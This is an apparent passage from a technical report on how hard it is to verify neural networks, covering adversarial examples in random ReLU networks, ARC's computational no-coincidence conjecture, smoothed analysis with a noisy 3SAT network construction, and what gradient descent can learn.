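*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that, for random ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers, one gradient step of relative length about √(log(1/δ)/d) flips the sign of the output with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant in this length grows exponentially with depth. The theorem also requires the smallest layer to be wider than a power of the logarithm of the largest. In the proof, that power is 240 for one hidden layer, so no network that anyone could build meets the condition. The evidence at realistic sizes comes from experiments, such as those that Bubeck and colleagues report for multi-layer networks.

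Bartlett and colleagues also prove that some limit on depth is necessary. If the depth grows polynomially with d, a random ReLU network has a constant probability of being close to a constant function, in which case small changes to the input don't flip its sign.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extends the results to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image. If every activation is odd (σ(−z) = −σ(z), as with tanh), then the network f satisfies f(−x) = −f(x), so it is positive and negative on equal portions of the input sphere. In high dimensions, almost every point of a sphere lies close to any set that covers half of it. Rotating the input doesn't change the distribution of a random first layer, so a fixed input behaves like a random point on the sphere, and an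 input whose output has the opposite sign is probably nearby.

For a fully connected network, this puts an input with the opposite output sign within a distance of τ/√(d − 2) times the length of x, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32). A probability of 99% requires τ of about 13, which makes the distance 47% of the length of x at d = 784. In the convolutional case, d is the number of channels at each position. A colour photograph has three, which is far too few for the bound to be useful. The argument also gives no algorithm for finding the violation, so it doesn't provide an errorless heuristic.

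| Random network | Width | Depth | What the theorem provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, smooth activation | Below exponential in d | One hidden layer | One gradient step |
| Fully connected, ReLU | Smallest layer above a power of the log of the largest | Constant | One gradient step |
| Fully connected, general activation | Any growing width | One hidden layer, with a multi-layer version | One gradient step |
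| Convolutional first layer, odd activations | Any | Any | Existence only |
| Convolutional, ReLU | Channels grow faster than the log of the input size | Constant | Existence only |

### Which radii this settles

We can turn these theorems into statements about verification by defining a distribution over instances. We draw a ReLU network with one hidden layer as above, fix a centre x of length √d, and require the output to have the same sign as at x for all inputs within Euclidean distance r of x.

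If r grows with d, however slowly, nearly every instance is unsafe, and one gradient step proves it by flipping the sign of the network's output. The algorithm is an errorless heuristic because it can check whether the sign has flipped and answer "don't know" if it hasn't. But its failure rate is fixed for a given r, so the theorem alone doesn't give an errorless heuristic scheme, which must achieve any desired failure rate given enough time.

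If r is constant, some instances are safe and others are unsafe. Under a linear approximation of f, about 68% of instances are unsafe at r = 1 and 8% at r = 0.1. If r shrinks to zero, nearly all instances are safe, and the task is to prove that they are.

A simple certifier does this for moderately wide networks. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so moving x by δ changes f by at most ‖W‖·‖δ‖, where W is the matrix with rows wᵢ and ‖W‖ is its spectral norm. This bound holds for every network, and the norm is easy to compute. The certifier proves an instance safe whenever r is below |f(x)|/‖W‖. For Gaussian weights, ‖W‖ is almost always close to 1 + √(k/d). The table compares the certified radius with the distance at which a gradient step flips the sign, for an instance with 784 inputs and the median |f(x)| of 0.48.

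| Hidden neurons | Certifier proves safety up to | Gradient step succeeds from |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 78,400 | 0.043 | 0.67 |
| 7,840,000 | 0.0047 | 0.67 |

If the width is a fixed multiple of d, the two radii differ only by a constant factor. If the width grows faster than d, the gap widens without limit. Most instances inside the gap are safe when d is large, because most random networks are nearly linear over the whole ball, as the proof by Bubeck and colleagues shows. But a certifier can't rely on this, because the network it receives may be an exception. None of these theorems gives an efficient certifier for the gap or evidence against one. Such evidence would probably require a planted distribution of nearly Gaussian networks, as in the previous section.

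Boxes behave similarly. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(x) = g·x, where g is its gradient at x. If f is close to linear over a box of radius ε, the sign can flip exactly when |g·x| < ε‖g‖₁. A first-layer neuron is unstable under the same condition, with its weights in place of g, and g is also nearly Gaussian. The earlier percentages for unstable neurons therefore also estimate the share of unsafe instances. For a digit-like centre with 784 pixels, this share is about 5.5% at radius 0.001 and 51% at 0.01. The average critical radius is about 0.011, whereas Bosman and colleagues measured an average of 0.072 for one trained digit classifier. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that Gaussian weights are a poor guide to the critical radii of trained networks.

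### Hard to learn is not hard to verify

Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, prove a hardness result for learning random networks rather than verifying them. Their networks have n inputs and about log² n hidden ReLU neurons with random weights. The network adds up the neurons' outputs and clips the sum to between 0 and 1. The learning algorithm receives inputs paired with the network's outputs, but not the weights, and has to produce a predictor with mean squared error of at most 0.1.

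"Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights" proves that no polynomial-time algorithm learns depth-2 networks for most weights and every input distribution, if refuting random K-SAT formulas is hard. The assumption is that for every d there is a K such that no efficient algorithm refutes random formulas with n variables and n^d clauses of K literals each. The result covers Gaussian, uniform and ±r weights, among others. It also implies that no property shared by most random weight matrices is enough to make learning easy.

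This doesn't answer the verification question, because a verifier is given the weights. The adversary in the learning problem can also choose the input distribution after seeing the weights, while verification involves no input distribution. Some verification questions about these networks are easy. All the output weights are 1, so the sum before clipping is a convex function of the input, and a linear program can find its minimum over a box by minimising t₁ + … + tₘ subject to tᵢ ≥ wᵢ·x and tᵢ ≥ 0. So for every network of this kind, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the output always stays above a threshold. Checking that it always stays below a threshold by trying every on/off pattern takes about n^(log n) linear programs, which is slightly more than polynomial.

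### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for ways to explain the behaviour of neural networks, has proposed a conjecture about verifying random circuits, which Neyman stated in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The conjecture formalizes the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

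The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate is a bijection, so different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit C that maps 3n bits to 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. Checking whether C has property P has the form of a verification instance, with a circuit in place of a network. The allowed inputs are the strings ending in n zeros, and a violation is an allowed input whose output also ends in n zeros.

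Property P is extremely rare if random circuits behave like random permutations. There are 2^(2n) allowed inputs, and each gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^(−n), so we expect about 2^n violations. The probability of none is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

At n = 5 the heuristic estimate for P is about 10^(−14). For large n the true probability is higher than the estimate, because some simple circuits have the property, such as the one that flips every bit. In the distribution that Neyman suggests, a circuit has n² layers of n three-bit gates, with random wiring and each gate chosen from the 8! bijections on three bits. At n = 20, each circuit in this family is drawn with probability at least 2^(−232,000), while the heuristic estimate is about 2^(−1,500,000).

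So a circuit that has property P almost certainly has some structure that explains it. The conjecture is that an efficient program can check such explanations. It states that a polynomial-time verifier V exists which reads a circuit C and an advice string π, and meets two conditions:

- If C has property P, then V accepts C with some advice string of polynomial length.
- For 99% of random circuits, V rejects every advice string.

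Two earlier drafts failed because of the distribution or the property. In one, the circuits had a single output bit, and the property meant to be rare was that the output is always 1. But many natural distributions of random circuits consist mostly of constant functions, so the property isn't surprising. A verifier could also pass without advice by trying a few random inputs. The next draft used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Sampling no longer worked, but ordinary random circuits still didn't behave like random functions, whereas random reversible circuits seem to.

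If V had to reject every circuit without property P, and not just 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Given an ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit that maps (x, y, z) to itself if D(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. Allowed inputs have z all zeros, so the reversible circuit violates P exactly when some x satisfies D. An errorless V would therefore provide short certificates of unsatisfiability, which is coNP-complete, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, short certificates exist for property P.

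The 99% condition is much weaker than what a certifier has to meet:

| | Needs an advice string | Safe instances it accepts | Unsafe instances it may accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier | No | Some or most | None |
| Errorless proof checker, if NP = coNP | Yes | All | None |
| Verifier in the conjecture | Yes | All | Up to about 1% of random circuits |

Neyman explains why V probably has to accept some unsafe circuits. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and has no visible structure on the other 2n. Only 2^n different inputs to the second part matter, and each produces a violation with probability 2^(−n), so the circuit has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every such circuit that has P, and the only structure available to explain the property is that the first n bits are unchanged. Unsafe circuits of this kind share that structure, so V will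 accept them too. V's acceptance is therefore evidence that a circuit has P but doesn't guarantee it, and someone still has to find the advice string.

Neyman thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has property P by chance. Refuting it would also be hard, because a refutation would prove NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP. This is because if NP = coNP, an errorless V exists and the conjecture holds, provided that property P is as rare as expected. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published proof or refutation.

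### Can the 99% be raised?

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, an online post from March 2025, argues that the exact percentage doesn't matter much. Suppose V accepts 1% of the unsafe random circuits, and let L be the set of unsafe circuits that V accepts with some advice. A violating input and an accepted advice string together prove that a circuit is in L, so L is in NP. Finding violations in reversible circuits is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time reduction f turns each circuit C into a circuit f(C) that is unsafe exactly when C is in L.

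The improved verifier accepts C only if V accepts one advice string for C and another for f(C). If C is safe, it is not in L, so f(C) is also safe and both strings exist. If C is in L, then f(C) is unsafe, and the improved verifier errs only if V also wrongly accepts f(C). If V rejects f(C) for at least a fraction δ of the circuits in L, the error rate is multiplied by at most 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, 44 rounds of this improvement reduce the error rate from 1% to 0.01%.

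If f squares the length of its input, the exponent in the running time can double in every round, so 44 rounds could multiply the exponent by 2^44. For any fixed error rate, the verifier still runs in polynomial time, but the polynomial grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, so the argument doesn't show that NP = coNP.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the same δ > 0 is available in every round, which the post calls Reduction-Regularity. V's guarantee covers random circuits, but the outputs of a reduction are not random, which is also why a reduction can violate Levin's domination condition. V might accept every circuit that f produces from L, making the extra check useless. The post's author considers the assumption reasonable because a reduction that passes through SAT would probably destroy whatever structure misled V, but a commenter saw no reason why it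 should hold. The author leans towards thinking the original conjecture is false. If the assumption were true, the argument would make the conjecture somewhat less plausible, since the conjecture would then imply a much stronger statement.

### A version for neural networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) ask which random networks could replace the reversible circuits. The estimate for property P assumes that outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, so they look for networks whose outputs meet this condition.

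They consider networks of width n without biases, with inputs of length √n and Gaussian weights scaled so that every neuron's input has variance 1 at every layer. Take two different network inputs, and let c be the correlation between a neuron's two resulting values before the activation. In the limit of infinite width, the correlation at the next layer is a function C(c). They calculate it by writing the activation σ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian distribution. If aⱼ is the coefficient of the j-th polynomial, then

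C(c) = (a₀² + a₁²c + 2a₂²c² + 6a₃²c³ + …) / E[σ(z)²],

where z is a standard Gaussian number and the general term is j!·aⱼ²·cʲ. All the coefficients are nonnegative and they add up to 1, so C(1) = 1, and identical inputs stay identical. The constant term is E[σ(z)]²/E[σ(z)²]. It is zero exactly when the activation has mean zero. Otherwise, even uncorrelated inputs become correlated after one layer.

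Dunbar and Aaronson prove that for any activation that isn't a straight line, repeatedly applying C to a correlation strictly between −1 and 1 leads to a single fixed point between 0 and 1. The fixed point is 0 exactly when the activation has mean zero, as tanh does. ReLU has a positive mean, and its fixed point is 1. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes the mean zero and moves the fixed point to 0. Starting from a correlation of 0.5, the values are:

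| Layers | ReLU | ReLU − 1/√(2π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

With plain ReLU, the outputs on different inputs become more alike as depth grows, consistent with the finding by Bartlett and colleagues that very deep random ReLU networks are nearly constant. With a zero-mean activation, the correlations between outputs on different inputs shrink exponentially with depth.

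Real networks have finite width n, so Dunbar and Aaronson use an expansion in powers of 1/n by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, ignoring terms of order 1/n² on the assumption that they stay small. Even then, the remaining correction is negligible only if the width grows exponentially with depth, which limits the depth to about log n. The correlations therefore shrink to a power of 1/n. By contrast, Gay and colleagues proved that the dependence between outputs is exponentially small for random reversible circuits of polynomial size.

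Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. The allowed inputs are the 2^n vectors with entries of −1 or 1, and a violation is an input for which all n outputs are negative. The two conditions on V are the same as before. The gradient attacks above don't directly apply, because they flip the sign of one output, while a violation here needs n negative outputs. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

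However, the property as worded doesn't seem to be rare. Once the last hidden layer is fixed, the n outputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0, so any one input makes them all negative with probability 2^(−n). With 2^n inputs, the expected number of violations is 1. If the outputs on different inputs were independent, about 37% of networks would have no violation. V would have to accept all of these and reject 99% of random networks, which is impossible. Requiring only the first n/2 outputs to be negative would fix this, since the expected number of violations would then be 2^(n/2) and the chance of none about e^(−2^(n/2)). But the theorem can't confirm this estimate, because its error is of the order of a power of 1/n, far larger than probabilities such as 2^(−n/2).

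### Estimating an average is not bounding a maximum

ARC's researchers have more definite results on the related problem of estimating a random network's average output. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take a particular fully connected network with Gaussian weights and estimate its mean output over Gaussian inputs. The usual method runs the network on about 1/ε² random inputs to get a typical error of ε. Each run takes about n² operations at width n and fixed depth, so the total is about n²/ε².

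Instead of running the network on inputs, the algorithm passes means and covariances from layer to layer. In the first layer, if x is a standard Gaussian vector, then w·x is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation ‖w‖, and the mean of ReLU(w·x) is exactly ‖w‖/√(2π). Later layers receive sums of many weakly dependent terms, which are only approximately Gaussian, so the algorithm also tracks higher-order cumulants, which are zero for a Gaussian distribution and measure the departure from one. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of roughly 1/n^K.

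Wu and colleagues prove that this takes about n/ε² operations in total, a factor of n fewer than sampling. The theorem covers polynomial activations, a fixed number of layers, and target errors ε of at most about 1/n. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. These figures count arithmetic operations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because the researchers didn't optimize them for the hardware.

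As the two-neuron network showed, an instance can be unsafe even if violations are too rare to show up in an average. For example, the median ReLU network from the radius table has 784 inputs, and a gradient step of length 0.67 brings its output to zero. The instance is therefore unsafe if perturbations of length up to 2 are allowed. But if the network is close to linear, a random perturbation of length 2 flips the sign with probability below 10^(−20), and the average output over these perturbations is almost exactly f(x), with the same sign.

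Estimating the probability of a violation would be more informative than estimating the mean output. In some of ARC's experiments, the algorithm used about as much computation as sampling N inputs and estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. But deciding whether an instance is safe would require distinguishing a probability of 10^(−20) from zero. The accuracy guarantee also holds only on average over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network can be badly wrong.

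The algorithm depends on the weights being random, because it tracks only the largest departures from a Gaussian distribution that random weights produce. Matching sampling when depth grows in proportion to width is still an open problem. For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects to need advice that identifies which other departures matter, similar to the advice string in the no-coincidence conjecture. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of its researchers wrote that the group did not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of such structure, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

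## Random noise added to a network chosen by an adversary

In worst-case analysis an adversary chooses every digit of the network, and with random weights the adversary chooses nothing. Smoothed complexity lies between the two. An adversary picks an instance, random noise changes it slightly, and the cost is the expected running time for the adversary's worst choice. Spielman and Teng, in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, write this cost for inputs x of size n as

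C(n, σ) = max over x of E[T(x + σ‖x‖r)],

where T is the running time, r is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers and σ is the noise level. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if C(n, σ) is at most polynomial in n and 1/σ.

Spielman and Teng introduced the idea in 2001 to explain why the simplex method, which solves linear programs by walking from corner to corner of the feasible region, is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time on some constructed programs. For d variables and n constraints, their first bound on the smoothed running time grew like σ^(−30) d^55 n^86. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) lowered the bound to σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) steps, up to logarithmic factors.

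The networks in NP-hardness proofs look just as fragile. In the 3SAT network at the start of the report, a tiny error in one weight can break the exact clause count or the components that force inputs to be 0 or 1. If all hard networks depend on exact weights like these, noise would remove the hardness, and a verifier could be fast on almost every network close to any given one.

Noise helps when a problem is hard because its numbers are long. One example is the knapsack problem, choosing items under a weight limit, when each weight has n binary digits. *Smoothed Complexity Theory* (Bläser and Manthey, 2012) shows that after random perturbation, the first log n or so digits of each number almost always determine the answer. An algorithm that is slow only on large numbers can then finish in polynomial time. But Sälzer and Lange proved that verification is hard even when weights take only three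 values, so its hardness doesn't come from long numbers. This doesn't prove that noisy networks are hard to verify, because noise can also change the answer. If it makes a safe network unsafe, a fast verifier for the noisy network reveals nothing about the formula that the original network encoded. A hardness proof therefore needs networks whose answers don't change when noise is added.

### Soltanalian's noise model

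Soltanalian constructs such networks in a technical report of July 2026. The adversary chooses a network with one hidden layer and all weights and biases between −1 and 1, together with an input box and a threshold for the output. Soltanalian then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight and bias, rounds the result to B binary digits after the point and clips it, as described earlier. B depends on the number of binary digits in the instance. The box and the threshold do not change, and missing connections stay missing, so a neuron with three inputs still has three inputs afterwards.

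If B were small, rounding could undo most of the noise. The adversary's network therefore includes one neuron with an input weight of 2^(−20) and a bias of −1. Its input is always negative, so it never contributes to the output, but writing down its weight requires B to be at least 20.

The verifier receives the noisy network and must always answer correctly for it. By the theorem, unless NP ⊆ BPP, no such verifier has an expected running time polynomial in the network size, B and 1/σ for every choice by the adversary. BPP is the class of problems that randomized polynomial-time algorithms solve with a small probability of error, and few complexity theorists expect it to contain NP.

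### Four neurons per clause

For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", the network computes

(2/3)·[ReLU(x₁ − ½) + ReLU(x₂ − ½) + ReLU(x₃ − ½)] − ReLU((x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 − ⅓).

A negated variable enters as 1 − x. The first three neurons add to the output when literals exceed ½, and the fourth, the overflow neuron, subtracts the excess when several literals are true.

| Input | First three neurons | Overflow neuron | Output |
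|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

A satisfied clause contributes 1/3 however many of its literals are true, and an unsatisfied clause contributes 0. The last row shows the improvement over the earlier network, whose clause term 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 at (½, ½, ½), the same value it gives a satisfied clause. The new clause term penalises fractional inputs, so the network doesn't need extra components to force its inputs to 0 or 1.

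Fractional inputs never help, because rounding every input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, never lowers a clause's contribution. If no literal in a clause exceeds ½, the first three neurons are off and the clause contributes at most 0, which is no more than it contributes after rounding. If some literal exceeds ½, the clause contributes exactly 1/3 after rounding and at most 1/3 before. Since ReLU(z) ≥ z, the clause's output before rounding is at most 1/3 plus a sum over its literals. A literal with value t above ½ adds (2/3)(t − ½) − t/3 = (t − 1)/3 ≤ 0, and any other literal adds −t/3 ≤ 0.

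The full network adds up the outputs of all m clauses. Rounding lowers none of them, so the maximum over the unit box occurs at a true/false assignment and equals

(m − u*)/3,

where u* is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. Every one of the 4m clause neurons is unstable over the box.

### A margin that grows with the formula

In an ordinary 3SAT reduction, an unsatisfiable formula with m clauses may have an assignment that leaves only one clause false. The network's maximum output is then (m − 1)/3 instead of m/3. With a threshold halfway between, the margin is 1/6 on either side, however large the formula is.

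Soltanalian starts instead from Johan Håstad's theorem that, for any fixed ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses. A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, so the fraction can't be lowered below 7/8. With ε = 1/40 the fraction is 9/10, and the network's maximum output is m/3 = 20m/60 for a satisfiable formula and at most 18m/60 for the others. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 19m/60, so satisfiable formulas give unsafe instances and the others give safe ones, with a margin of at least m/60 in both cases.

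The answer survives if noise changes the output by less than m/60 at every input in the box simultaneously. To bound the change, Soltanalian gives each parameter an influence, which is the most that an error of size 1 in it could change the output:

- An error in a hidden neuron's input weight or bias changes the neuron's output by at most the size of the error, because the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and ReLU never amplifies a difference. Clipping keeps the neuron's output weight between −2 and 2, so the influence is at most 2.
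- An error in an output weight is multiplied by the neuron's original output, which is at most ½ for a literal neuron and ⅔ for an overflow neuron.

For each clause, the three literal neurons contribute 3 × (2 + 2 + ½) = 13.5 to the total weight on the errors, and the overflow neuron contributes at most 4 × 2 + ⅔, for a total of about 22.2. The average absolute value of Gaussian noise is about 0.8σ, so at σ = 2^(−11), or about 0.0005, the weighted errors add up to about 0.0086 per clause on average, while the margin is 0.0167 per clause. The total error and the total margin both grow in proportion to the number of clauses m, but the random fluctuations in the total error grow only like √m. A standard concentration inequality for Gaussian variables, with an allowance for rounding, shows that the answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). The construction uses 64 copies of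 the formula with separate variables, so m is at least 64 and the failure probability is at most about 0.03%.

Each clause has its own four neurons, which reduces the fluctuations. If all clauses containing x₁ shared one neuron for it, an error in that neuron's weight would be multiplied by the number of those clauses.

With the constant margin of 1/6, an average error of 0.0086 per clause uses up the margin at about 19 clauses, and the proof guarantees nothing for larger formulas. Shrinking the noise in proportion to 1/m would repair the proof. The result would still rule out polynomial smoothed complexity, because the definition lets the running time grow polynomially in 1/σ, but it would leave open whether verification becomes easy at a fixed noise level as networks grow. The growing margin settles that question, since the theorem then holds at σ = 2^(−11) for every size. Soltanalian notes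 that networks built from the maximum-cut problem offer another way to get a growing margin.

### From a fast verifier to an algorithm for NP

Suppose a correct verifier had an expected running time of at most Q on the noisy version of every network, where Q is a polynomial in the quantities above. It would yield a randomized algorithm for Håstad's problem:

1. Copy the formula 64 times, and build the network with threshold 19m/60.
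2. Draw the noise and apply it to every weight and bias.
3. Run the verifier for 100Q steps.
4. If it answers "unsafe", report that the formula is satisfiable. If it answers "safe", report that it isn't. If it hasn't finished, guess.

By Markov's inequality, the verifier fails to finish with probability at most 1%. The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most 0.03%. The algorithm can only draw the rounded noise approximately, from the probability table described earlier, but it can make the sampling error arbitrarily small in polynomial time. The total probability of error is below 2%. Håstad's problem is NP-hard, so every problem in NP would have such an algorithm.

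Soltanalian states the theorem for expected running time, but the argument works equally well with Levin's weaker condition, which also limits the probability of a long run. It even rules out an efficient verifier that usually answers "don't know", provided the verifier never errs and gives an answer on at least 1% of the noisy versions of every network. If such a verifier existed, we could run it on 1,000 fresh draws of noise, and at least one run would almost certainly produce an answer. With somewhat more copies of the formula, the chance that noise had changed the answer in any of the 1,000 runs would remain negligible. The same reasoning rules out an efficient certifier that proves at least 1% of the noisy versions safe whenever the original is safe by a margin of m/60.

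### Computational checks

The experiments test whether the formulas behave as the proof predicts, without measuring whether verifiers are slow. The basic block has three inputs and eight clauses, and therefore 32 neurons. The maximum is 8/3 in a satisfiable block. In an unsatisfiable block, every assignment leaves one clause false, so the maximum is 7/3. Larger networks combine up to 128 blocks (4,096 neurons) with separate inputs. Their maximum is the sum of the blocks' maxima, so they are easy to verify.

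For each kind of block and each of ten noise levels, Soltanalian computed the exact maximum of each of 300 noisy blocks. A network with one hidden layer and three inputs reaches its maximum at a point where three planes meet. Each plane is either a face of the box or a place where a neuron switches, so there are 8,436 candidate points per block. Soltanalian cross-checked 44 blocks with mixed-integer programming, and all the results agreed to within 10^(−14).

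At σ = 0.042, the noise preserved the answer for 69.5% of single blocks and 99.1% of networks with 128 blocks, averaged over the two kinds. This is 86 times the noise level in the theorem, so the proved level is very conservative for these networks. At σ = 0.063, adding blocks didn't bring the rate to 100%, because the noise shifted the maximum in one direction on average, and this shift also grew with the number of blocks.

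Another experiment measured the noise level at which the proof's bound guarantees the answer in only half of the draws. When every block contributed to the margin, this level barely changed, from 0.00115 for one block to 0.00113 for 128. When only one block contained a false clause, so that the margin stayed at 1/6, the level fell to 0.0000085, which matches the prediction that it is inversely proportional to the number of blocks. The true answer may survive more noise than the bound guarantees.

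### How much the theorem excludes

The theorem shows that not every hard network is surrounded by easy ones. Adding noise to the weights removes exact coincidences, such as two neurons that switch at the same place, but it doesn't change which variables occur together in which clauses, and that pattern makes these networks hard. The theorem doesn't show that noisy networks are hard in general, because for each noise level the adversary needs only one network of each size that stays hard under the noise.

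The noise model also favours the adversary most in the pattern of connections, because noise never adds a missing connection. If it gave a small weight to every missing connection, each hidden neuron would have n noisy input weights, and at σ = 2^(−11) the bound above would fail once the network had more than four inputs. The proof would then need noise that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) raise a similar issue for linear programs in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*. They object that Spielman and Teng's noise makes every entry nonzero, whereas fewer than 0.1% of the entries in most practical programs are nonzero. They also show that if the noise leaves zeros untouched, the simplex method with one common rule for choosing the next corner still takes exponential time on a classic example.

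The noise is absolute, so its effect on a network depends on the size of the weights. In the adversary's network, the weights that matter are at least 1/3, and noise of 0.0005 changes them by about 0.15% or less. A layer with 784 inputs often starts training with weights of around 0.04, which the same noise changes by more than 1%. Spielman and Teng avoid this dependence by scaling the noise to the length of the whole input vector. In their convention, Soltanalian's noise level shrinks like 1/√m, which is still only polynomially small.

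Soltanalian makes no claim about how long verifiers take on trained networks, and lists cases that the theorem leaves open, including networks with a fixed number of inputs, few unstable neurons, special architectures or margins that result from training. Training is partly random, because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random, but the resulting noise isn't independent across weights, so training doesn't fit the model of an adversary followed by independent noise. Bach and colleagues raise the same objection for linear programs, whose coefficients can look random but be related in ways that independent noise destroys.

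Noise helps more with learning than with verification. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) describes an algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues that learns networks with one hidden layer from Gaussian inputs if the weight matrix is nondegenerate, which small random noise almost always ensures. The paper proves that learning networks with two hidden layers stays hard despite the noise, assuming that certain simple pseudorandom generators exist. Verification is already hard with one hidden layer, and Soltanalian's theorem assumes only that NP ⊄ BPP, which is a worst-case assumption.

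Verification gets harder still if an adversary chooses the errors. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, considers changes to a network's weights, such as those caused by a fault in stored parameters, and asks whether some choice of weights within given small ranges would allow a violation. This question is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for networks without ReLUs, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed. Wurm notes that neither this result nor Soltanalian's theorem implies the other.

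As of October 2026, Wurm's paper seems to be the only published response to Soltanalian's, and there is no sign that Soltanalian's paper has been peer reviewed or revised. Soltanalian, the sole author, thanks Vincent Froese for feedback and acknowledges substantial use of large language models to explore and audit the proof, design the experiments and draft the text. These are reasons for caution, but the proof is short. Apart from Håstad's theorem and the concentration inequality, its main steps are the clause identity and the sum of influences, which a reader can check by hand.

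The construction also gives a distribution without an adversary, although Soltanalian doesn't discuss it. We can draw a random 3SAT formula with n variables and 250n clauses, build the network and add the noise. With that many clauses, almost every formula has no assignment that satisfies 90% of them, so almost every noisy network is safe. A satisfiable formula almost always gives an unsafe network. As with the noiseless networks, Feige's hypothesis implies that no efficient certifier proves two thirds of them safe, provided that the hypothesis also covers randomized algorithms with the tiny chance of error that the noise adds. Like the random 3SAT networks in VNN-COMP, which have no noise, these networks encode formulas instead of being trained on data.

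## Networks trained by gradient descent

Most networks that people want to verify are trained by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on training examples. Once its details are fixed, training is a sampler, so it defines a distribution over verification instances. These instances might be easier than the ones in hardness proofs, which use networks built to encode logic formulas.

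That expectation conflates which function the network learns, how many of its neurons are unstable around typical inputs, and how long a verifier takes. A simple function can be hard to verify. The output of a network built from an unsatisfiable 3SAT formula never exceeds its threshold, so as a yes-or-no classifier the network always outputs "no", but proving this is hard. The number of unstable neurons doesn't determine the running time either. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* includes a family of networks whose neurons are all unstable but are paired so that, for every input, at least one neuron in each pair is on. The verifier PyRAT solved all 14 instances in 21 seconds on average, while Marabou solved only two within ten minutes.

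### What gradient descent can produce

If any starting network is allowed, the condition "trained by gradient descent" does not exclude any network. We can start from a network that encodes a 3SAT formula and use its own outputs as the training labels. The error is then zero on every example, so the gradient is zero and the weights never change.

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, set such cases aside, because a network that starts with the answer learns nothing. They ask whether a network can learn an unknown function when its starting weights don't depend on that function. Their theorem has these conditions:

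- The inputs are random strings of n bits, and an unknown yes-or-no function F, itself drawn at random, supplies the labels.
- Some polynomial-time algorithm can learn from polynomially many examples to predict the label of a new input with probability α.
- The proof chooses the architecture, the activation function and the starting weights. A program can build them in polynomial time without knowing F.
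- Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one example per step, and each example comes with two extra random bits.

After polynomially many steps, the trained network predicts new labels correctly with probability α − o(1). In the construction, some weights act as memory that the gradient updates rewrite, and the network as a whole emulates the learning algorithm. The result still holds if the updates have errors of up to 1/(n²t) per weight in each of t steps. A single starting network also works for every problem that some algorithm can solve within a fixed polynomial limit on examples and time.

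Abbe and Sandon conclude that nobody can prove limits on deep learning without further restrictions, because SGD alone can carry out any efficient learning algorithm. For the same reason, a claim that trained networks are easy to verify must restrict the data, the architecture and the starting weights. Random starting weights are one natural restriction, and their theorem about SGD doesn't cover them.

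The number of examples per step also affects what gradient descent can learn. Abbe and Sandon prove that gradient descent on the full data distribution, with a little noise, can't learn parities efficiently. A parity is the product of an unknown subset of the input coordinates, each of which is +1 or −1. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a gradient averaged over all inputs hardly depends on which parity generated the labels. SGD on single examples avoids this averaging and can learn parities.

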